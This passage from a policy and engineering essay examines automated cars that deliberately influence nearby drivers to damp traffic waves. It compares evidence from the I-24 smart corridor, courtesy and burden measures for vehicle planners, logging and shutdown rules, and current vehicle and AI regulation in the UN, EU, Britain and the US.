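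Gu and Han's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025) makes a better comparison, using other motorways around Nashville to predict what would have happened without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the prediction and sideswipes 3.2% below. The paper also reports 18.1% fewer serious-injury crashes, but its table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of about 29, which is an increase. (The percentage would be right if the 34 were a misprint for 24.) The state's own evaluation, Castro and Barbour's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), reports a slight rise in serious injuries, from 31 to 33 a year. The drop in rear-end crashes is the most reliable of these findings, and it fits a system that warns people about queues. USDOT's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section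 of I-95* (2026) also reports lower crash rates in Virginia, by 9% for rear-end crashes and 22% for fatal and injury crashes.

Commuters didn't get to work sooner. Gu and Han found that the westbound rush-hour journey averaged 27.9 minutes in the two years before the signs and 31.9 in the two years after. The journey had already been getting about three minutes longer each year, and traffic was growing, so the signs may not have caused the increase. Congestion also began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which Gu and Han think is probably due to the system's cautious settings. Castro and Barbour report almost no change in travel time, but their average speeds are around 62 mph, so most of the driving they cover can't have been in rush-hour queues.

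Between September 2023 and April 2024, Gu and Han compared the average speed in each lane with the posted limit, allowing a 5 mph margin. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane, typically above 80% in the lane beside it, and lowest in the fast lane. Drivers heading to Nashville in the morning complied less than those going home. These figures probably overstate how well drivers obeyed the signs, because drivers in a queue can't speed and the limits follow the speed of traffic. Gu and Han recommend police or automated enforcement, since commuters who see no penalty may learn to ignore the signs.

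### A police car in front

A police car can slow traffic without signs. He and colleagues describe a video from California in which one swerves across a motorway to hold the vehicles behind it to about 70 km/h. They don't know how traffic behaved farther back, and accept that the officer may have had a purpose other than clearing a jam. If this was a Highway Patrol car, the officer had clear authority under California's Vehicle Code. Section 2410 lets the patrol direct traffic as conditions require in an emergency, to keep traffic moving, or to keep it safe, and section 2800 makes it an offence to disobey an officer's lawful order.

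He and colleagues suggest that police could use the same method against traffic waves. The officer would approach a wave slowly, over at least several hundred metres, and speed up as it cleared. They found no field test of this "jam-absorption driving", and they warn that cars may pack together behind the slow vehicle and start a new wave. Colorado has tried pace cars on Interstate 70. *Optimal Control for Speed Harmonization of Automated Vehicles* (2016) cites a newspaper headline in which the state transport department says they work, "just not all the time".

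When an officer paces traffic, drivers can see who is slowing them, though not always why. Pacing also requires an officer to be in the right place before the wave arrives, so it suits an occasional hazard better than a jam that forms every weekday.

### Automated cars that carry the limit with them

In a hybrid approach, the authority chooses the speed and an automated car follows it. Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) equipped a car to receive I-24's posted limits over the mobile network and adjust its speed to them in heavy morning traffic. Drivers behind such a car have to slow down too, unless they can pass.

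Suppose 30% of human drivers obey a speed limit, and 5% of cars are automated and always obey it. The automated cars raise the share of cars obeying the limit only from 30% to 33.5%, but each one also holds back the drivers behind it. Zhang and colleagues propose using such cars as a next step for I-24. The driver behind has little reason to complain, because the car is keeping to a legal limit that the driver can also see. But the car may be dangerously slow for its lane, a problem that Nice and colleagues' later compromise controller addresses.

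The hybrid depends on the car having the current speed limit. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) notes that digital maps often omit temporary limits in roadworks and that many driver-assistance systems don't adjust to them. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) assumes that connected automated cars obey perfectly, an assumption a reviewer should test.

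How well the hybrid works also depends on how many of these cars are on the road. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* (2026) simulates sending speed limits to connected automated cars. A controller designed for a fixed share of them can have less influence than predicted when fewer are present, so the paper proposes planning for several possible shares. The hybrid is open only if road signs also display the limits. If an authority sends them only to the cars, the drivers behind again don't know why they are being slowed.

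### What openness costs

| | Posted limits | Police pacing | Automated cars obeying posted limits | Unannounced wave-damping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Signs about every half mile on I-24 | Obvious, but the reason may not be | Limit visible, car may not be | Slow car visible, purpose hidden |
| Compliance | Weakest in the fast lane | High while police hold every lane | Cars obey; followers must slow or pass | Followers must slow or pass |
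| Cost | High | An officer and a car each time | Low where signs exist | Low |
| Precision | Steps of 10 mph at fixed points | Continuous, at one moving point | Limited by the signs | Continuous, at each car |
| Refusal | Only by breaking the law | Only by disobeying an officer | Passing, but not above the limit | Passing lawfully, if there is room |
| Accountability | Road authority | Police | Authority for the limit, maker for the car | Maker, often unknown to the driver |

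Cost is the manufacturer's best argument. Castro and Barbour put the cost of the I-24 project at $74.5 million, plus $1 million a year to run it, though that paid for more than speed limits. They calculate benefits of nearly five times the cost over 15 years, while Gu and Han calculate only 1.13 times over ten years with a higher discount rate. Much of the gap comes from different estimates of crash savings, which are $29.8 million a year in one evaluation and $10.1 million in the other. Each death is officially valued at $13.2 million, so one more or fewer in a year changes these totals considerably.

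Automated cars are also more precise than road signs. The I-24 software averages its sensor data over 90 seconds, and a wave moving at 20 km/h travels 500 metres in that time. By the time a sign changes, the wave may be most of the way to the next sign. A gap-keeping car responds to the vehicle in front many times a second.

Open traffic control leaves drivers less freedom on the road than a gap-keeping car does, because they can lawfully overtake the car but can't lawfully ignore a speed limit. But drivers who object to a limit know whom to complain to, can contest a ticket in court and can vote for a government with other priorities. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page links to videos explaining the signs, and Zhang and colleagues have published the control software. Public control can still be hard to scrutinize. Gu and Han complain that consultants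 and contractors hold much of the operating data, which makes independent evaluation harder.

### When a sign is enough

If the aim is to stop people driving fast into the back of a queue, a road that already has signs for posted limits doesn't need the hidden car. The signs warn every lane at once, and the evidence on rear-end crashes is better for them than for wave-damping cars. Where the problem is an isolated wave, the authority should try Dutch-style limits first, even if this means relaxing a rule like the one on I-24 that keeps limits close to the traffic speed. If too few drivers obey, the authority should next try automated cars that follow the signs.

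A wave-damping car may do what signs can't on roads that have no signs, or where waves come too close together for signs half a mile apart to separate them. On I-24, its maker would have to show what the car adds to the existing signs. The 100-car test doesn't show this because it took place before the state switched the signs on. A new trial should therefore compare wave-damping cars both with posted limits alone and with cars that obey those limits.

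Even where only a car will work, the need to use one doesn't justify keeping its purpose secret, because its steady speed damps the traffic wave whether or not the driver behind knows what it is for. To justify secrecy, a manufacturer would have to show that announcing the scheme leads so many drivers to cut in front of the car that the benefit disappears.

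## Writing the limits into the vehicle's planner

Suppose an authority allows gap-keeping cars on a road without signs, or lets merging cars request space, on condition that they don't burden any other driver unreasonably. A planner can't act on "unreasonably". Somebody has to turn it into a measure of burden, a baseline and a set of limits, and each choice changes what the car does.

### A cost for making another driver worse off

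The planner in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{car}} + w \,\max\left(0,\; C_{\text{driver}} - C_{\text{alt}}\right)$$

$C_{\text{car}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. $C_{\text{driver}}$ is the predicted cost to the other driver after they respond to the manoeuvre, and $C_{\text{alt}}$ is the cost to that driver under a stated alternative. The second part is the courtesy term, and the weight $w$ sets how much it counts.

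The paper rejects the simpler formula of adding the driver's whole cost because it would penalize the car for trouble it hadn't caused, such as a slow lorry in front of that driver, and might make the car too cautious. Under the paper's formula, the car gets no reward for leaving the driver better off than under the alternative. The paper bases this on the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. It also means that if a designer includes such a term for every nearby driver, a benefit to one can't offset a burden on another.

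In an invented example, merging now has a cost of 4 for the car and raises the other driver's cost from 5 to 9. Waiting has a cost of 6 for the car and leaves the other driver's cost at 5. If the planner gives weight $w$ to the increase in the other driver's cost, merging totals $4 + 4w$ and waiting totals 6, so the car waits if $w$ is above 0.5.

The paper estimates the weight on its courtesy term from 100 lane changes that people made on Interstate 80 in California. A cost function with that term reproduced 53 other lane changes more closely than one without it, which suggests that drivers take some account of each other. But the paper warns that a model of how people drive may not be the right target for a car, and that the weight is difficult to set. It suggests a higher weight when the car is empty.

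### Worse off than what?

The paper tries three alternatives: the automated car is absent, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it continues as it was. In an ordinary lane change, all three give the same result because the driver would have kept going in each case.

The alternatives lead to different behavior when a driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. If the alternative is that the car is absent or perfectly helpful, the driver could have turned at once, so a courteous car slows down. If the alternative is that the car holds its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car can go first without being discourteous.

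The same thing can happen in the invented example. If the driver's cost under the alternative is 8 instead of 5, merging adds only 1, and the car waits only if $w$ is above 2. If that cost is 9 or more, no weight would make the car wait. So a manufacturer could advertise a very high courtesy weight and still sell a car that cuts in.

The "carrying on as it was" baseline has another weakness. The planner recalculates it at every step, so once the car has begun to drift over, the planner would compare the next move with continuing to drift. The reviewer should insist on a baseline fixed before the manoeuvre starts, such as staying in lane at a steady speed.

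For the other two cars, using the car's absence as the baseline would count too much as a burden. Any lawful car would burden a speeding driver, and any car would burden the person behind it in a queue. A fairer baseline for the gap-keeping car is an attentive driver at a normal distance. For the speed-holding car, it is a driver who keeps to the limit and doesn't react to the person behind.

The planner must also look far enough ahead to count the delay it causes. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* simulated a planner that looked ahead ten steps of a tenth of a second, or one second in total. If a merge cost a driver five seconds, most of that loss would come after the period the planner considers.

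### Many small gains against one burden

The courtesy term covers only one person. In one simulation, the car backs up to block a third vehicle so that the favoured driver can get past, which the paper notes may not be practical on real roads. On a busy road, a designer would want the term to cover everyone, but that creates a problem.

Suppose merging also smooths the traffic and saves each of ten followers 0.3. If the designer subtracts that gain, merging totals $4 + 4w - 3$, and the car waits only if $w$ is above 1.25. With $n$ followers, the condition is

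$$w > \frac{2 + 0.3\,n}{4}$$

A hundred followers raise the threshold to 8. Whatever weight the designer picks, a long enough queue will outweigh the driver who has to brake, and a larger weight only increases the length required. This is another form of the lorry driver's problem.

If the planner forbids any manoeuvre that raises another driver's cost by more than a fixed cap, say 2, the car can't make a merge that exceeds the cap, however many people would gain. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) shows how to build such a cap for physical risk. Its planner first checks each possible path against a maximum acceptable risk, then compares costs only among the paths that pass. A car behind a group of cyclists stays there if overtaking would exceed the maximum, even if overtaking scores better on everything else. When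 no path passes, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk until an acceptable path appears.

A cap on delay or inconvenience could work the same way. The car could exceed it to avoid a crash, but never to save fuel.

Geisslinger and colleagues compare the paths that pass by weighing the average risk, the differences between people's risks and the greatest possible harm to anyone. They give less weight to the risk to people who created the danger, but always some weight. This approach suits the speed-holding car, whose designer may give little weight to a speeding driver's lost time but can't ignore that driver's safety.

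Any cap is somewhat arbitrary, and a planner limited only by a cap will go all the way to it whenever doing so improves its objective. Designers therefore also need the courtesy term to restrain the planner below the cap.

### Measuring the influence

A real cap needs a quantity that engineers can measure. One method is to predict the driver's path with and without the automated car. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) defines an "interactivity score" as the squared distance between the two predictions. If a driver is predicted to be 15, 30 and 45 metres along the road after one, two and three seconds without the car, but 14, 26 and 36 metres along with it, the score is $1 + 16 + 81 = 98$.

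The score would be the same if the car had helped the driver get 1, 4 and 9 metres further, so it measures influence, not harm. Li and colleagues designed it to help their simulated car judge which drivers it can negotiate with. A regulator might want to cap the score, but a planner could also use it to find drivers to push.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) compares probabilities instead of single paths. Its courtesy reward is

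$$\exp\left(-\sum_u P_{\text{without}}(u)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{without}}(u)}{P_{\text{with}}(u)}\right)$$

where $u$ runs over the things the other driver might do. It equals 1 if the automated car changes nothing. Suppose a driver would have carried on 90% of the time and braked 10%. If the car makes those chances even, the reward falls to 0.69, and if it reverses them, to 0.17. This reveals an influence that only sometimes makes a driver brake, but it also treats a change the driver welcomes as discourteous.

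Both methods attribute every difference to the automated car. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for somebody three cars ahead, but accepts the error as a useful approximation. This is reasonable for a car choosing a gap, but less so for a regulator deciding whether the car's maker broke a limit.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure the options that a driver loses. They calculate how many of the driver's possible accelerations, in any direction, would avoid a collision, and compare that amount $V$ with what it would have been if the automated car had made the normally expected move:

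$$\text{FeAR} = \frac{V_{\text{expected}} - V_{\text{actual}}}{V_{\text{expected}}}$$

A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options scores 0.3. The pedestrian, who slows down and gives the robot 10% more options, scores −0.1. Of the measures here, this one comes closest to capturing the worry about coercion, which depends on whether a driver has an acceptable way to refuse. By this measure, slowing down can be less polite than speeding up, contrary to a common assumption. In one simulated crossing, a vehicle restricted the other more by slowing down than by speeding up and getting out of the way.

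The score depends heavily on the expected move. A car that makes that move scores zero by definition, so a manufacturer that listed edging over as the expected move would measure no influence from it. The score can also miss shared responsibility. When two vehicles close in on a stationary one from both sides, each can score zero because the other would have hit it anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups, which a fleet operator would need.

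George and colleagues say their calculation is too slow for real-time driving, so it suits approval tests and investigations. They also found that minimising the average score and minimising the worst-affected person's score led to very different manoeuvres. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that risk generally differs depending on whose viewpoint the planner takes. A limit on individual burdens therefore has to apply to each nearby road user separately.

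### Limits on gap, speed, delay and repetition

Wave-damping controllers already contain some hard limits. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let learned software choose the car's acceleration only while the gap is within bounds. If the gap grows beyond 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer, the car must accelerate. If the time to a collision falls to six seconds, it must brake at 3 m/s². (The calculation slightly exaggerates the car's own speed, so two cars both travelling at 30 m/s must stay at least 30 metres apart.)

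The upper limit is loosest in slow traffic. At 5 m/s, 120 metres is a 24-second gap, which few drivers behind would tolerate. The braking rule can also burden the driver behind, who must brake firmly when the car does so in response to somebody cutting in too closely. Designers should test how each limit affects the driver behind as well as the car in front.

*Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Fu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2023) describes a softer rule, used in the design behind the Nashville speed planner. The rule adds 2 m/s to the car's commanded speed for every second of time gap beyond two seconds, partly to keep the behaviour socially acceptable. In simulation, fuel economy rose by 18% while the controlled cars covered 0.58% less distance, equivalent to about five seconds in a 15-minute drive. Fu and colleagues measured this small average loss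 afterwards, but nothing in the controller stops one driver from losing much more.

Other designs limit speed differences. Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes (2025), in *Traffic Smoothing Through Automated Vehicle Control with Optimal Parameter Selection*, restrict how far the car's target speed may depart from the speed of the car ahead:

$$|v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{ahead}}| \le \frac{s_{\text{start}} - s_{\min}}{T}$$

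Here $s_{\text{start}}$ is the gap at the start, $s_{\min}$ is the smallest safe gap and $T$ is how long the disturbance might last. With gaps of 30 and 10 metres and a disturbance of 40 seconds, the limit is 0.5 m/s. Wang and colleagues derived the limit to prevent collisions, but their example controller applies it in both directions, so a car that tracks its target closely can't let the gap grow by more than 20 metres in that time either. The fuel saving in their simulations was at most 2.74%, compared with over 15% for Lichtlé and colleagues' looser limits. The simulated traffic differed, so the limits may explain only part of the difference in savings. Wang and colleagues also left out lane changes, and a car that matches its leader's speed may still be much slower than traffic in the next lane.

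None of these controllers caps the delay to another driver directly. A designer could estimate it for the driver behind as

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\text{extra gap}}{\text{speed}} + \text{cut-ins} \times \text{time lost per cut-in}$$

An extra 90 metres of gap at 15 m/s delays the driver behind by six seconds. If three vehicles then cut in and each adds two seconds, the total delay is twelve seconds. Under a ten-second cap, the car would have to start closing the gap before the third cut-in. Closing the gap later doesn't recover the time lost to cut-ins, so a limit on the gap alone isn't enough. The car also needs a rear-facing sensor. Lichtlé and colleagues' controller takes input only about the vehicle in front, so it couldn't detect whether the same person had been stuck behind it for ten minutes.

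Repeated targeting is the hardest burden to limit. Within one trip, a car can track the vehicles around it and avoid testing the same driver twice. It can also stop seeking space from a driver who has declined to give it, and move aside or return to a normal gap after a few minutes in front of the same person. To limit repetition across many mornings, it would have to recognise people, and a fleet-wide record of number plates would itself be a serious intrusion. The operator could instead rotate the lanes and times in which its cars leave long gaps, so that a lorry driver with a fixed shift isn't always behind one of those cars. Volunteers with regular commutes could help check whether the rotation works.

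### Stating society's aims as a formula

Setting these caps and weights means deciding how much one person may lose for the sake of others. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that society should write such decisions down as an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what counts as good or bad driving. They mainly discuss when a car may break a traffic rule for safety, for example by speeding briefly to finish overtaking or by mounting the kerb to avoid a crash. They found no consensus on either among the 178 responses to a British consultation.

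Reed and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary rules aren't enough. The first is that traffic law relies on human discretion. For example, under Britain's Road Traffic Act, people drive "without reasonable consideration" only if they inconvenience somebody, but the definition Reed and colleagues quote doesn't specify how much inconvenience is too much. The second is that software can't work out the missing values from examples of driving, because examples show what people did and not whether they should have done it. People therefore have to write the function, with safety as its main aim. Governments could vary it by region and revise it as evidence comes in, and manufacturers could still give their cars different driving styles within it.

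Reed and colleagues oppose letting users change the function. Other researchers have proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic driving. With such a knob, a late passenger in the merging car could lower the courtesy weight and leave people outside the car worse off.

One objection is that no formula can capture these limits. Reed and colleagues cite Peter Eckersley's work on impossibility theorems, which show that a single score can't satisfy several ethical requirements that each seem reasonable. They answer that their functions would score outcomes and also who acts, what kind of action it is, and how those affected and those watching see it as events unfold. They describe this framework as a scaffold that society fills in. The conflict remains, because whoever fills it in must still decide whether a hundred small fuel savings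 can outweigh one driver's hard braking.

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, raises a different objection in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He argues that a car can't reliably calculate whose injury would do less harm and shouldn't try. Drivers owe a duty of care to each road user, so a car may not avoid a cyclist by swerving into someone who was obeying the law. He says engineers can turn this duty into fairly simple requirements, such as a safe following distance and a prudent speed.

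Gerdes is discussing unavoidable collisions, but his argument applies to any danger that a car creates for one driver so that others can save fuel. The argument is much weaker when the car only delays a driver by a few seconds. The specification can combine the two approaches by using fixed rules for danger and a weighted formula, under a cap, for inconvenience.

Reed and colleagues expect that a manufacturer could use the goal function after a collision to show that its car had acted ethically. The manufacturer also has to show that the car's predictions are right, because the car scores predicted outcomes. A car that wrongly predicts that a driver will brake can follow the goal function perfectly and still cause a crash.

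### What to record and when to switch off

Automated cars can record their own position, speed and braking continuously, but most of the burden falls on other people. The single-car test in *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* combined the car's own log with roadside camera tracks of the vehicles around it. On roads without cameras, the car's rear sensors would have to do this. For each deliberate influence, the log should contain:

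- the manoeuvres the planner compared, with the predicted cost of each to the other driver
- the baseline, weights and limits in force, and the software version
- what the driver did, from a few seconds before the manoeuvre until traffic settled
- any limit the car reached, and its response.

Investigators can use such logs to ask what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) does this with video from a car's front camera, but assumes that other road users don't respond to the change. It therefore covers only about the first second, before other drivers can react. That could help explain a collision, but not estimate how long a driver was delayed.

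The log must also continue after the controller switches off. In the single-car test, a close cut-in or very hard braking ahead could disengage the controller, and the driver then restored the gap manually. If analysts counted only the time under automatic control, they would treat the aftermath of the worst events as human driving.

| Warning sign | What to count | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
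| Cut-ins | Vehicles entering the gap per kilometre | The gap is too long for this road |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking by the next few drivers behind | The car acts too late or too abruptly |
| Tailgating | Share of time the follower is less than a second behind | The car is too slow for its lane |
| Retaliation | Drivers who pass and then brake sharply, or speed up when the car signals | People resent the car or have learned to resist it |

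Rear-end collisions deserve particular attention because surprising the driver behind can cause a crash. Reed and colleagues cite research by Noah Goodall finding that other vehicles struck automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. Goodall thinks the way automated cars stop at junctions is a likely cause, so the figure doesn't measure the danger of gap-keeping.

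A fleet operator should monitor hard braking by the drivers behind its cars, because crashes are too rare to give an early warning. Suppose drivers behind ordinary cars brake hard twice per 1,000 kilometres. Over 10,000 kilometres, which a thousand gap-keeping cars could cover in one morning, the operator would expect 20 such events if the function made no difference. If the rule is to switch the function off at 30 events, chance alone would trigger it about 2% of the time, while a true doubling of the rate would trigger it about 95% of the time. These figures assume that the events are independent. Rain could make everyone brake more, so the operator should compare with cars that have the function switched off on the same morning. Over ten mornings, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%, which is acceptable for a function whose main benefit is saving fuel.

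The car and its operator must make some decisions without waiting for statistics. The car should abandon a merge as soon as the other driver fails to make room, and return to a normal gap if the follower stays dangerously close. The operator should switch the function off on a whole road when cut-ins or hard braking pass the agreed threshold. It should switch the function off across the fleet if a software fault makes the cars exceed a hard limit or if their logs stop arriving.

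The specification also has to define what each car does when the function is switched off. The merging car can signal and wait. The gap-keeping car can't simply revert to factory cruise control if that system amplifies traffic waves. A hundred cars closing their gaps at once could also start a new wave, so they should close them gradually. The operator should restart the function only after finding the cause of the shutdown and repeating the test that would have detected it.

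## Deciding who sets the limits

Engineers can program a car to delay other drivers by no more than ten seconds, but they can't determine from their data whether the limit should be ten seconds or thirty. Someone has to make that choice, and it matters who does, because the company that sells the car gains from a looser limit and the driver behind doesn't know there is one.

Setting the limits involves four separate decisions:

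- what counts as a benefit (less fuel, shorter journeys or fewer crashes), and which benefit matters most
- how much of the burden any one driver may bear
- which means are off limits even when the benefit is large, such as frightening a driver with a bluff
- who checks that the cars do what their makers promised.

Skill at one of these gives little authority over the others. An engineer can calculate how much fuel a longer gap would save but has no special standing to decide how much a lorry driver may be delayed, while a parliament has that standing but couldn't interpret the log from a vehicle's planning software.

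### Companies choose first

Companies currently make most of these choices when they decide how assertively their cars drive. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's driverless taxis, once known for timid driving, had begun to behave more like human cab drivers. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said the company wanted the taxis to be "confidently assertive" and needed this to operate in a city as busy as San Francisco.

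Waymo has a reasonable case, because a taxi that waits for a perfect opening holds up everyone behind it, and a bolder one may reduce the total delay. But the bolder taxi also shifts some of that delay to the driver who has to let it in, and the company alone decided how much. The British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, cites Waymo's own research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. That is good evidence about safety, but the data end in January 2025, before the newspaper's report of bolder driving, and crash figures don't include drivers who only had to brake.

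Tesla leaves part of the choice to the person in the car, but the drivers whom the car passes or cuts in front of have no say in the setting. In October 2025, the company released a driving profile called "Mad Max" for its supervised driving software, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and pointed out that the human driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

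Regulators usually step in after a driving style has reached the road. In 2022 Tesla recalled software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, and in December 2025 Waymo issued a recall after its taxis had passed stopped school buses. In both cases the cars had violated a specific traffic rule. Regulators have much less basis for acting against a car that makes other people brake but violates no such rule.

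### What traffic law forbids already

Traffic law limits how far one driver may hold up another. California, like most US states, forbids driving so slowly that it impedes the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety or to comply with the law. A gap-keeping car has a good defence if it averages the same speed as the queue ahead, but a weak one if it is much slower, because saving fuel isn't a safety reason. The speed-holding car complies with the law by keeping to the limit, but California also requires vehicles slower than the normal flow to keep right, so the car can't stay in a faster lane to restrain drivers there.

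Germany's road traffic regulations set a stricter standard, under which nobody may obstruct or inconvenience another road user more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. The merging car would struggle to meet this, since it could have waited. The gap-keeping car might too, because the extra 12 seconds of gap is avoidable. The rule has no exception for obstructing one driver to help twenty others, so it protects the lorry driver but also makes wave damping difficult.

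In Britain, the Highway Code advises drivers to make sure before changing lanes that they won't force another road user to change course or speed. The merging car plans to force such a change. The Code also advises drivers never to obstruct someone who wants to pass. Much of the Code is advice, but a court can take a breach of it into account.

These rules apply whatever the purpose of the obstruction, so they cover deliberate influence without mentioning it. They are hard to enforce because they rely on a police officer happening to see one driver make one manoeuvre. An officer who sees a single car leaving a long gap cannot know that a thousand others are doing the same, or that the lorry driver behind it was behind another such car yesterday.

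A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself.

### What regulators check before approval

The newest approval rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body through which governments agree common vehicle standards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They will also have to run an organisation-wide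 safety management system.

The rules, now called Regulation 185, aren't in force yet. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), they will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so they can't take effect before late January 2027. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a final verdict on the technology.

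Regulation 185 comes closest to this subject in its requirement on "unreasonable disruption" to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify it. Under the proposal, a car doesn't breach the requirement merely because others have to adapt their speed in normal interactions, such as when it joins from a slip road, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn. That is sensible, because a car that never made anyone slow down couldn't leave a side street. But the maker of a merging car could easily argue that edging in is a normal interaction. The summary doesn't distinguish a car that happens to slow someone from one that chose its manoeuvre because that person would brake.

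The guidance couldn't impose a ban in any case. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes it as explanatory text that introduces no new obligations. One proposal in the same set could still help a reviewer, because it calls for manufacturers to test with other road users who represent a broad range of real behaviour. For a merging car, that range ought to include people who refuse to give way.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (number 2022/1426) already requires them to adapt to traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow, and to interact safely with other road users. It also calls for anticipation that keeps the vehicle's speed stable, which favours a car that keeps its gap gently over one that brakes late. However, its only numerical limit on discomfort is for people inside the vehicle. Where passengers may stand or travel without a seat belt, acceleration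 normally can't exceed 2.4 m/s² in any horizontal direction. The regulation sets no similar limit on the delay or hard braking that the vehicle may cause for the driver behind.

The regulation's recording rules have a similar gap. A car has to record a lane change it abandons, but it has to store the start and end of a completed one only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an abandoned change, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or an event that triggers the crash recorder. If the merging car frightens a driver into braking but completes its merge, and none of these events follows within 30 seconds, the regulation doesn't require any record of the merge. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, so a manufacturer should check these details against the current text.

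Britain has not finished writing the rules under its 2024 Act. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they authorise a vehicle and when they assess the whole self-driving fleet's performance each year. The government proposed ten draft principles in June 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

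The Act sets two aims for the principles. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads should be safer because of them. The Department for Transport's paper breaks careful and competent driving into five kinds of behaviour, including interaction with other road users. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence mentioned smooth driving, anticipating others and communicating with them. It would be hard to call a planner that bluffs careful. One respondent also warned of accidental influence, saying that an overcautious automated car might make human drivers more aggressive. But none of the five behaviours addresses a car that influences people on purpose. The Act's two aims are about safety, so they don't help a minister weigh fuel savings against the time another road user loses.

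The United States has no federal standard for how driverless software should treat other drivers. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against equipment and crash standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. States decide who may operate on their roads and enforce traffic law. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on a companion to the UN regulation, written under a different treaty that the United States has joined. Countries in that treaty are expected to start the process of adopting a new regulation, but they can decline if they explain why in writing.

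NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists possible chapters, including work zones, remote assistance and "behavioral competencies". None has a title about influencing other drivers, but the chapter on behavioral competencies could cover it if a company or safety group that wants a federal position requests one in the roughly eight months left.

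| Rules | Nearest duty towards other drivers | Covers a car that controls only its speed? | Names deliberate influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | No unreasonable disruption to traffic | No | Not in the guidance summaries |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Avoid disrupting traffic flow and interact safely | No | Not in its performance requirements |
| Britain's 2024 Act and draft principles | Match a careful and competent driver | No | Not among the five behaviours |
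| US federal law | No unreasonable safety risk | Yes, through recalls | No |
| Traffic law | Don't obstruct others | Yes, through its driver | No, but the purpose rarely matters |

The third column may be the most important for wave damping. The new approval rules cover systems that do all the driving. The Nashville cars controlled only their speed while a person steered, so a manufacturer could sell the same function as improved cruise control and avoid all these rules. The person at the wheel would then be responsible for obstructing traffic, even though the manufacturer had chosen the gap to the car ahead.

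### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act addresses deliberate influence directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm to somebody or be reasonably likely to.

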